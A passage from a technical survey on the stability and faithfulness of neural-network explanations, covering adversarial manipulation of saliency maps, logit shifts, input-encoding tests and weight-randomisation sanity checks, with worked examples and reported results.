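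With $\epsilon = 8$, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5, and the scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. For one test image of a sunflower, the most influential training images were sunflowers and yellow petals before the attack and pink and red roses after it, although the network became even more confident in the label "sunflower". For another image, the ranking almost exactly reversed, with a rank correlation of $-0.98$, while the network's confidence in "rose" fell only from 99.5% to 98.1%.

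Random noise had much less effect here. At a size of about 10, it lowered the rank correlation to 0.8 on average, and the most influential images usually stayed the same.

Because only the last layer was trained and the others were frozen, the model is a logistic regression on fixed image features, and its training loss is convex. The instability therefore doesn't come from the non-convex training that complicates influence functions for deep networks. The gradient of the test loss is the prediction error multiplied by the feature vector. The error is a single number that rescales every influence score equally, so their ranking can change only if the feature vector changes direction. The frozen layers must have represented two nearly identical photographs quite differently, even though the model assigned both to the same class.

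### Curvature and the number of inputs

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the attacks on saliency maps by the curvature of the score $S$ as a function of the input. For a small perturbation,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is here the Hessian over the inputs. A linear model has $H=0$, so its gradient map never changes. The simplest model with some curvature passes a weighted sum through a nonlinear function, $S=g(w^\top x)$. The relative change in the score of feature $i$ is then

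$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i}=\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta .$$

If each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, the attacker maximizes $w^\top\delta$ by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. This gives $w^\top\delta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the weight vector has length 1 and all $d$ weights have the same magnitude, each magnitude is $1/\sqrt d$ and their sum is $\sqrt d$. The sum is 10 for 100 inputs and about 388 for the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour image, so many changes that are individually too small to see add up to a large $w^\top\delta$.

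However, this model can't reproduce the experiments. The right-hand side of the formula doesn't depend on $i$, so the perturbation multiplies every feature's score by the same factor and the order of the features stays the same. Once the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, as in the experiments, the map does not change. The workshop version also points out that the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the score most, so an attacker could not change the explanation without also changing the prediction.

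Reordering the features takes at least one more layer. With hidden units $j$, weights $w_j$ and output weights $v_j$, the score is $S=\sum_j v_j\,g(w_j^\top x)$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla S=\sum_j v_j\,g'(w_j^\top x)\,w_j .$$

The gradient is now a mixture of several weight vectors, and a perturbation can change the proportions.

For example, suppose one hidden unit reads the left half of a 224 by 224 colour image and another reads the right half. Each unit weights its inputs equally, with a weight vector of length 1, and the score is the sum of the units' softplus outputs. Changing every pixel value in one half by 8 out of 255 can move that half's unit by 8.6. If the left unit starts at $-4.3$ and the right unit at $4.3$, brightening the left half and darkening the right half by this amount swaps the two values. The score stays the same, but the gradients, which were about 74 times as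 large on the right as on the left, are now larger on the left by the same ratio. In a 32 by 32 image, the same change to each pixel value could move each unit by only 1.2, and the largest gradient ratio it could reverse in this way would be less than 2.

In real networks, too, the fragility of the explanation is largely separate from the fragility of the prediction. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the score fastest and the direction that changes the gradient map fastest, and found that the two were generally close to perpendicular. A small step in the direction that changes the map fastest therefore hardly affects the score, which is why the attacks succeed. The angle is unsurprising, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

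### Steering a map to a chosen picture

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes a more ambitious attack that makes the map match a target the attacker chooses. In the paper's opening example, the map for the altered photograph displays the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

Write $h(x)$ for the map, $h^t$ for the target and $g(x)$ for the network's vector of outputs. Starting from the original image $x$, the attack uses gradient descent to find an altered image $x'$ that minimises

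$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps all the outputs, not just the predicted label, close to their original values. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. This attack also replaces ReLU with softplus during the search, then tests the result on the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods on the image network VGG-16, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network by fixed rules. For each method they ran 100 attacks, each using two random ImageNet photographs. They altered one photograph so that its map would match the other's, giving a picture of a dog, for instance, the map for a picture of a cat. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets, even though the altered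 photographs looked very similar to the originals. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. They got comparable results on three other networks.

Their theory concerns the set of inputs that give the winning class the same output. In two dimensions this set is a contour line, and in general it is a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to it, so if the gradient turns sharply over a short distance along the surface, the surface must bend sharply. On a circle of radius $R$, which has curvature $1/R$, moving a distance $s$ along the circle turns the perpendicular by $s/R$ radians.

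Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$ rescaled to length 1, let $d(p,p_0)$ be the length of the shortest path along the surface between two points, and let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the strongest curvature nearby. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0).$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely softplus approximates ReLU, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof first shows that the network's second derivatives are at most $\beta$ times a constant. The curvature of the surface in any direction is the second derivative in that direction divided by the length of the gradient. The theorem assumes that this length never falls below some positive number, so the curvature is at most $\beta C$. Adding up the gradient's changes in direction along the shortest path then gives the result.

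The theorem limits how much a map can change but doesn't guarantee that it will change. For ReLU, $\beta$ is infinite, so the theorem sets no limit. The contours of a ReLU network have corners, like those of the max function, and the gradient can turn by a large angle over an arbitrarily short distance. A lower $\beta$ gives a tighter limit, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing as a defence.

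*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises both studies as showing that a small perturbation can change a map by an arbitrarily large amount, which is too strong for a fixed ReLU network. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, and therefore finitely many gradients, so the change has a maximum size. The experiments show only that changes within this limit can still produce very misleading maps.

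### Is the network at fault, or the map?

Ghorbani and colleagues regard the network as fragile and do not consider the explanation methods broken. A gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the network is to infinitesimal changes at one input, and it does so correctly before and after the perturbation. The maps differ because the network's sensitivity is different at the original and perturbed inputs.

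This defence is correct for plain gradients, but it does not help people who read a map as showing the effect of large changes. A map that spells out a sentence over a photograph of a dog is no use to them, even if every entry is the exact derivative. A theorem by Yeh and colleagues implies that two sharply different maps for nearly the same input and output cannot both be accurate about large changes. Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues tested which of the two maps, if either, better predicted the effect of removing the highlighted features. Their results therefore show that the maps are unstable, but not how unfaithful the original map was.

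The network may also process the altered image differently, as Lyu and colleagues suggested with their two cat photographs. The flower experiment supports this, because the influence ranking could not have changed unless the image features had also changed.

### Ordinary noise and deliberate attacks

Such an attack requires someone who controls the input and wants to mislead the explanation's reader. That may be realistic when a company submits evidence to an auditor, but it is less so when a hospital examines its own scans. In the two-unit example, randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 would typically move each unit by about 0.03, compared with 8.6 for the attack. The effect of random noise does not grow with the number of pixels because most of the shifts cancel out.

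Even so, noise changed most of the top 1,000 pixels in SqueezeNet's maps. The two-unit model is smooth, while a ReLU network has many points where the gradient changes abruptly, and random noise probably pushes some units across them. The worst-case results are therefore a poor guide to how far a map's bright region will move in ordinary use, but the ranking of individual pixels is unreliable even without an attacker.

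Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, compared noise with an attack that doesn't require access to the network's parameters. They found the class that the network ranked second for an image, took a photograph that the network confidently assigned to that class, and computed the explanation for that photograph. They then faintly blended the photograph's highest-scoring pixels into the original image. They tested ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

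The table gives their results for gradient maps when they blended in the top 20% of the positively scored pixel values. The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences in score, as a percentage of the sum of the original scores. The last two columns give the average change in the network's confidence, in percentage points.

| Network | Blending weight | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
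| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.47 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 81.7% | 73.9% | 9.55 | 3.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.03 | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.15 | 119.4% | 75.0% | 6.45 | 1.72 |

For ResNet-18, plain noise changed the maps nearly as much as the attack did. With DeepLIFT SHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT that averages over many reference images, noise changed the maps by 15.1%, compared with 11.5% for the weakest version of the attack. The transformer's maps changed less than ResNet-18's under faint noise but more under deliberate changes. These percentages probably overstate how different the maps look to a reader, because doubling every score would count as a 100% change but leave the map looking the same. The comparison between noise and attack is also not quite even, because the noise was slightly less visible.

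### Vision transformers

Saliency maps for transformers may also be unstable, because the smooth activation functions that many of them use in place of ReLU can still bend sharply, even without corners. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) measured the share of pixels whose place in a map provably stays the same under any perturbation up to a given size. For gradient-based methods, that share was low on the transformer ViT-B/16, about the same as on four convolutional networks. A method that masks random parts of the image did much better on both kinds of network.

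The stability of a method can also depend on the network's design. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to eight image networks, including several kinds of transformer, and measured their stability with max-sensitivity. CAM-based methods, which combine a late layer's feature maps into a heatmap, were not very stable on transformers in which every image patch can attend to every other. Across all the qualities the benchmark tested, rankings of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

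Nishankar and colleagues also found that attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights from layer to layer, gave consistently stable maps that located the object poorly. Its formula doesn't include any class score, so it produces the same map whichever label a user asks about. Some of its stability may come from leaving out the class score, which the map is supposed to explain.

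Attention maps can be unstable for reasons unrelated to the curvature of the score. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, point out that attention weights are shares that sum to 1. No perturbation can change the map much if a layer always spreads its attention almost evenly, but an attacker may be able to move nearly all of the attention from one patch to another if the layer can concentrate it. Their theory implies that a higher learning rate in training tends to make gradient maps more stable but can make attention maps less stable. In their experiments on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the stability of both depended heavily on training choices that earlier studies seldom reported. A stability figure for "ViT-B/16" may therefore describe one training run more than the architecture.

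Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked a kind of saliency map that doesn't use gradients. CLIP is a model that matches images with text by turning both into vectors. Researchers often explain its answers by colouring each patch of the image according to how similar the patch's vector is to the text's. The attack tries to move the colour to a region unrelated to the answer, for example from a bench to the wall behind it. Across three versions of CLIP and three datasets, no average change in probability exceeded 0.004.

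The attack changed the maps only partly. On ImageNet, 45% to 55% of the patches that ranked highest before or after the attack ranked highest both times, which corresponds to a top-k overlap of roughly 62% to 71%. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the overlap was roughly 84% to 93%. As with the flowers, the attack also changed the network's internal representation of the image but not its prediction. In two of the three models, the ImageNet vectors before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction.

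### Language models

Words can't be changed as slightly as pixels can, so researchers either add noise to the vectors that represent the words or reword the sentence. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses both approaches to test scores for the words in a language model's input. It measures how much each score varies under random noise, then rewrites active sentences as passive ones, pairs the corresponding words and computes the rank correlation of their scores. Its own method was the most stable by both measures.

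*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) paraphrased film reviews and used SHAP to explain the predictions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. A score for the consistency of the explanations fell by 10% to 14% on paraphrased text, including a fall from 0.1097 to 0.0945 on one test set. Attributions shifted even where the label stayed the same. The study computed the score separately for the original and paraphrased reviews, so the fall does not measure how much the explanation changed between a review and its paraphrase.

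A paraphrase changes the input more than a 3% shift in brightness does, and it may be reasonable for the model to rely on different words afterwards. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about models that generate text one word at a time. The rankings and top five items from its method, RISE, stayed similar on average under paraphrase. Some competing methods had more stable rankings, but they tended to split the credit between the copies when a prompt contained the same instruction twice. RISE did this less. Changing the parts of the prompt that RISE ranked highest also had a larger effect on the model's behaviour, so by that test RISE was more faithful than those methods, although its rankings were somewhat less stable.

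## Same predictions with different explanations, and the reverse

The attacks in the previous section changed the input, but researchers have also kept the input fixed and changed the model. Some changed the model without changing any of its predictions and found that the explanation changed anyway, which is a failure of stability. Others replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers and found that some explanations hardly changed. This casts doubt on the faithfulness of those explanations, because they can't be showing much of what the model learned.

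### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns the class scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$, called logits, into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Many saliency maps are gradients of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that such a gradient can be almost anything. Add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit, and it cancels out of the probabilities:

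$$\frac{e^{z_c+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}} = \frac{e^g\,e^{z_c}}{e^g\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c.$$

But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c+\nabla g$. Taking $g(x)=v^\top x$ adds any chosen vector $v$ to the map.

For example, suppose a two-class model has the logits $z_1=2x_1$ and $z_2=0$, so the feature $x_2$ has no effect. At the input (1, 1) the logits are (2, 0) and the probability of class 1 is 0.88. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes them to (7, 5) but leaves the probabilities the same at this and every other input, so no test of the model's predictions could distinguish the two versions. Yet the gradient of the first logit is now (2, 5), which ranks the irrelevant feature above the relevant one.

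The obvious reply is to explain a quantity that the shift can't affect. The difference between two logits is one, because $g$ cancels in the subtraction. The log-probability is another. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j,$$

and adding $\nabla g$ to every $\nabla z_j$ makes no difference, because the probabilities sum to 1.

| Quantity explained | Gradient before the shift | Gradient after the shift |
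| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of class 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Logit of class 1 minus logit of class 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log-probability of class 1 | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

Both alternatives have drawbacks. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At the input (5, 1), where the probability is 0.99995, the entry for $x_1$ is only 0.00009. The gradient of a logit difference doesn't shrink this way, but the user has to choose a rival class, and the map then shows only why the model scored one label above that class.

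The shift does not affect these quantities, but some other changes that leave predictions nearly the same do. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that gradients of the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class, can differ greatly between models whose losses hardly differ. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_2)$ to the first logit only changes that logit by at most 0.001, but raises the slope in $x_2$ at $x_2=0$ from 0 to 10. Here the new gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes to $x_2$, because the model has become sensitive to them.

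The logit gradient in the table is also exact, as a derivative of the logit, but users want an explanation of the prediction, which no single logit determines. Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with the same output on every input get the same explanation. Logit gradients meet this requirement if the output is the logit, but not if it is the probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that current attribution methods generally leave unclear whether to use logits or probabilities. In its tests, methods based on integration did better with logits and CAM-based methods did better with probabilities, while results for gradient-based methods fluctuated.

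If training puts no limit on $g$, it is surprising that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of the data. If the classes are equally common, $e^{z_c(x)}$ can be read, up to a constant, as the probability density of images of class $c$. The logit gradient then shows which changes would make an image more typical of its class. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brought the implied density closer to the real one. The gradient maps became more structured and better as explanations, and pushing the density away from the real one made them worse. The extra term lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit-gradient map can highlight features that are typical of a class even if the network doesn't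 use them to distinguish that class from others.

Someone could also change a model's explanations on purpose while leaving its predictions the same. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered the image network VGG-19 without changing any of its probabilities. They then computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients. Heatmaps of the logits highlighted a part of the photograph unrelated to the answer, while heatmaps of the probabilities were unchanged. Lerma and Lucas also describe earlier work that tuned a network to give misleading maps while keeping its accuracy. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) mentions a worrying case for fairness, a biased classifier whose bias is hidden from LIME and SHAP.

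Influence scores can also differ between models that make the same predictions, as in the earlier example of two data sets with the same mean. A company that paid data providers by influence would pay them different amounts for two such models.

### Shifting the encoding of the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how a network receives its input. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network that expects values from −1 to 0. It has the same weights $w$, and only the constants $b$ in its first layer differ. If $m$ is the shift added to every image, setting $b_2=b_1-w^\top m$ cancels it:

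$$w^\top(x+m)+b_2=w^\top x+b_1.$$

Each unit therefore has the same value in both networks for a given digit. Both networks are 98.3% accurate, and their input gradients are identical. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable explanation should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

Plain gradients passed the test, and so did guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as they move backwards through each ReLU. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to sharpen a map, failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of all zeros. Whether SmoothGrad passed depended on the method whose maps it averaged.

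A two-pixel example shows why. Let the score be $2x_1+3x_2$, where $x_1$ lies on a white stroke and $x_2$ on the black background. In the first encoding, the input is (1, 0), the score is 2, and gradient times input gives (2, 0). The second encoding subtracts 1 from each pixel, so the same picture becomes (0, −1), and the score becomes $2x_1+3x_2+5$, which still equals 2. Gradient times input now gives (0, −3), which moves all the attribution from the stroke to the background.

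Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same two answers, but for this method the change is easy to defend. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the baseline is a different image even though the network hasn't changed. The scores (2, 0) correctly explain why the picture scores 2 more than an all-black one, and (0, −3) correctly explain why it scores 3 less than an all-white one. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) makes this defense, arguing that the comparison is unfair unless the zero baseline shifts along with the input. With that correction, the explanation stayed the same.

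In a more striking example, Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat to every image, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and again adjusted the constants to cancel it. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with either baseline then showed a cat as the explanation of a digit. The same reply applies here. A black baseline in the new encoding has no cat, so the network processes it as a picture with the cat subtracted, and the scores include the effect of adding the cat back. If the cat were also added to the baseline, the difference between input and baseline would be the same as before, and the cat would disappear from the map.

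*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the constant shift among its tests of fidelity and treats any change in the explanation as unwanted. That is too strict for methods with a baseline, because measuring the effect of a feature's absence requires defining absence first. For example, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a version of Shapley values that represents a feature's absence by its value in the baseline. The test is fairer to gradient times input, which has an implicit baseline of zero that users rarely think about.

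Kindermans and colleagues anticipated a practical weakness in this reply. A person who sees a cat in a digit's saliency map will notice that something is wrong, but a poor baseline for sound or text may give no such sign. Some later methods depend less on a single choice of baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one that averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. FRInGe's own method defines the reference by the model's predicted probabilities, so the user doesn't have to pick a reference image.

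### Equally accurate models

The networks so far gave the same probabilities on every input. Engineers more often compare models that have the same accuracy on a test set, which is a much weaker condition. Many different models can have about the same accuracy, which is known as the Rashomon effect. It arises because the data underspecify the model, meaning they don't determine which of these models training should produce.

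Suppose two features are always equal in the data, as when every photograph of a cow also shows grass. Three linear models then make identical predictions on all of it:

| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | Gradient | Prediction at (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2x_1$ | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| $2x_2$ | 2 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The gradients differ on which feature matters, but each is correct for its own model, as the last column confirms. They are misleading only if someone reads them as facts about cows. Averaging the three maps would hide these differences and describe only the third model correctly.

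If two models give the same output on every possible input, a difference between their saliency maps can't help anyone predict how those outputs respond to a change in features. The difference must come from something else, such as a shift in the logits or the choice of baseline. If the models agree only on the available data, the maps may reveal a difference in behavior that doesn't show up in that data. An engineer can check by changing the features on which the maps differ and running both models.

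Explanations that differ because the models differ can still be a problem for the person who receives one. A bank might train several equally accurate models on the same records and keep one more or less by chance. The reasons it gives a rejected applicant could be faithful to that model and still depend on which one it kept. Influence scores also vary between training runs.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

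Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked the opposite question of whether the map changes when the model does. They started by observing that some saliency maps look very like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no model, so the resemblance is a reason to suspect that the map doesn't depend on the model either, and looking at the map can't settle whether it does.

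"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputes the map after each step. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the rest intact. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than guessing on new images because it has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels.

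Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They compared maps by rank correlation, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed the weight test because their maps did not change however much of the network was random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map changed, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could have taken it for a genuine explanation.

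The failure was partly due to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed the bug. In their own experiments, guided backpropagation was still insensitive to the later layers, including the last, which determines the prediction.

When the top layers were randomized, the rank correlation of the signed scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input fell almost to zero, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high and the outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already explained much of this in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and others. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them a score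 of zero whatever the network, and these shared zeros dominate the comparison. If two maps share zeros at 80% of the pixels and have unrelated positive scores everywhere else, their rank correlation is about 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the non-black pixels, the correlation of the absolute values fell to about 0.4. It stayed that high because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between input and baseline, so bright pixels tend to get large scores in any network. Multiplying one digit by two unrelated random vectors gave nearly the same correlation, 0.42. Keeping the signs brought the correlation to zero.

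Sundararajan and Taly's reply successfully defends the attribution scores, but not the maps made from them. People look at the maps, often with the signs of the scores removed, and an outline that comes from the input looks like evidence about the network. Both authors accept that visualisation needs more work.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, can themselves add edges to a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, whose outputs pass through a ReLU and are then summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring units are active. This pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. Even a plain gradient map of an untrained filter can therefore trace the outline of an object.

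### Why some maps ignore the last layers

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. They began with a random three-layer network and extended the result to more realistic ones. One layer of random filters conveys the idea. Only filters that respond positively to a patch $x$ are active, and these lean towards $x$. For filters $w$ drawn from a standard normal distribution,

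$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1\{w^\top x>0\}\big]=\frac{x}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\|x\|}.$$

The backward pass adds up the active filters, each weighted by a signal from the layers above. In an ordinary gradient, these signals are both positive and negative, and they largely cancel when the upper layers are random. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, so the sum points towards the patch regardless of which class the signals came from.

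Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in a family of methods that includes common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods pass a score from the output down through the layers, splitting each unit's share among the units that contributed positively to it. Each layer therefore multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every starting vector to the same direction.

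Take a layer with the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and compare an explanation of "cat", which starts from (1, 0), with one of "dog", which starts from (0, 1). After one layer the scores are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After five such layers they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size, and what remains depends on the layers nearest the input. A gradient doesn't converge in this way, because its matrices also contain negative weights.

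Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors and measured how closely they had aligned at the early layers. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 200 images. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every method that modifies backpropagation. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, was one of the exceptions, but it also converged when they removed that interaction.

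Sixt and colleagues also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class, without changing the network. The converging methods gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM close to 1, while other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They suggest that few people had noticed this because the standard image collections show one object per picture, so a map that finds the object looks right for any label.

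The next table sets these results beside those of the constant-shift test, using the findings of Kindermans, Adebayo and Sixt and their colleagues.

| Method | Shift from 0–1 to −1–0 | Random weights in the last layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Map unchanged | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Map unchanged | Map hardly changes |
| PatternAttribution | Map unchanged | Map hardly changes, apart from its sign |
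| Gradient times input | Map changes | Signed scores change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the baseline | Signed scores change, outline remains |

PatternAttribution takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when a constant is added. It was the only attribution method Kindermans and colleagues tested that didn't show the cat. But an edge detector would also pass the uniform-shift test, since it responds only to differences between neighbouring pixels. A method can therefore easily pass a stability test if it depends little on the model.

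### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good saliency method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond most strongly to it, so a good method could give similar maps for both. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images researchers use for the comparison.

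They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both were 99% accurate. In another, they placed two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side and trained a network to label only the one belonging to a certain group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object each time. For an untrained network, both methods highlighted both photographs.

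Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the test and that it is too weak to distinguish between them. Their evidence, example maps from a few simple tasks, doesn't conflict with the theory. They compared fully trained networks with fully random ones, so every layer differed, and guided backpropagation can depend on the features the early layers have learned to detect while barely depending on how the last layer uses them.

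Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test as a ranking. Their first complaint is about SSIM, which rewards noise. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, one factor of the index is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes this factor very small. A method that drew a new random map for every network would therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this explains part of their success.

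Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the intact lower layers, it can't affect the network's output, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should give it a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose a layer has equal numbers of strong and weak units, and the strong ones are ten times as active. When the strong units' total contribution to the next layer is positive, the weak units' total matches or exceeds it in only about 3% of random draws. Networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of their behaviour. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated.

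The rankings also conflicted with the results of a blurring test. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation predicted the fall in the network's confidence better than gradients or integrated gradients did. They admit that blurred images are unusual inputs, and half-random networks are unusual too, but the blurring test at least examines a trained network that somebody might use.

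They accept that an explanation should change when a change of parameters alters the model's behaviour, but they recommend the test only for detecting whether the map responds at all. This is sound advice, but it doesn't weaken Sixt and colleagues' finding of nearly identical maps for two different classes. Those maps came from an intact network, so surviving activations or unusual weights can't explain the similarity. Someone who asks why the network chose "cat" over "dog" learns almost nothing from a map that would have been the same for "dog", though the map may still be useful for seeing which parts of the image the early layers respond to. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends a similar reading, that the maps represent the input information used in the decision and are not scores of importance.

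### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct the faults that Binder and colleagues had identified. Both of their versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) avoid randomising from the top down. Smooth MPRT averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which removes much of the noise that improves scores under SSIM. This worsened the scores of gradient methods most and narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some, but far from all, of the original difference.

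Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly across the bins. With $e$ the original map and $\hat e$ the map after the whole network has been randomised, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

If 70% of the scores fall in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomisation spreads them evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the result is 0.47. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex because the output of a random network is closer to chance. But the result would be zero if the bright region of a map moved from one corner to the opposite one, because the histogram would stay the same.

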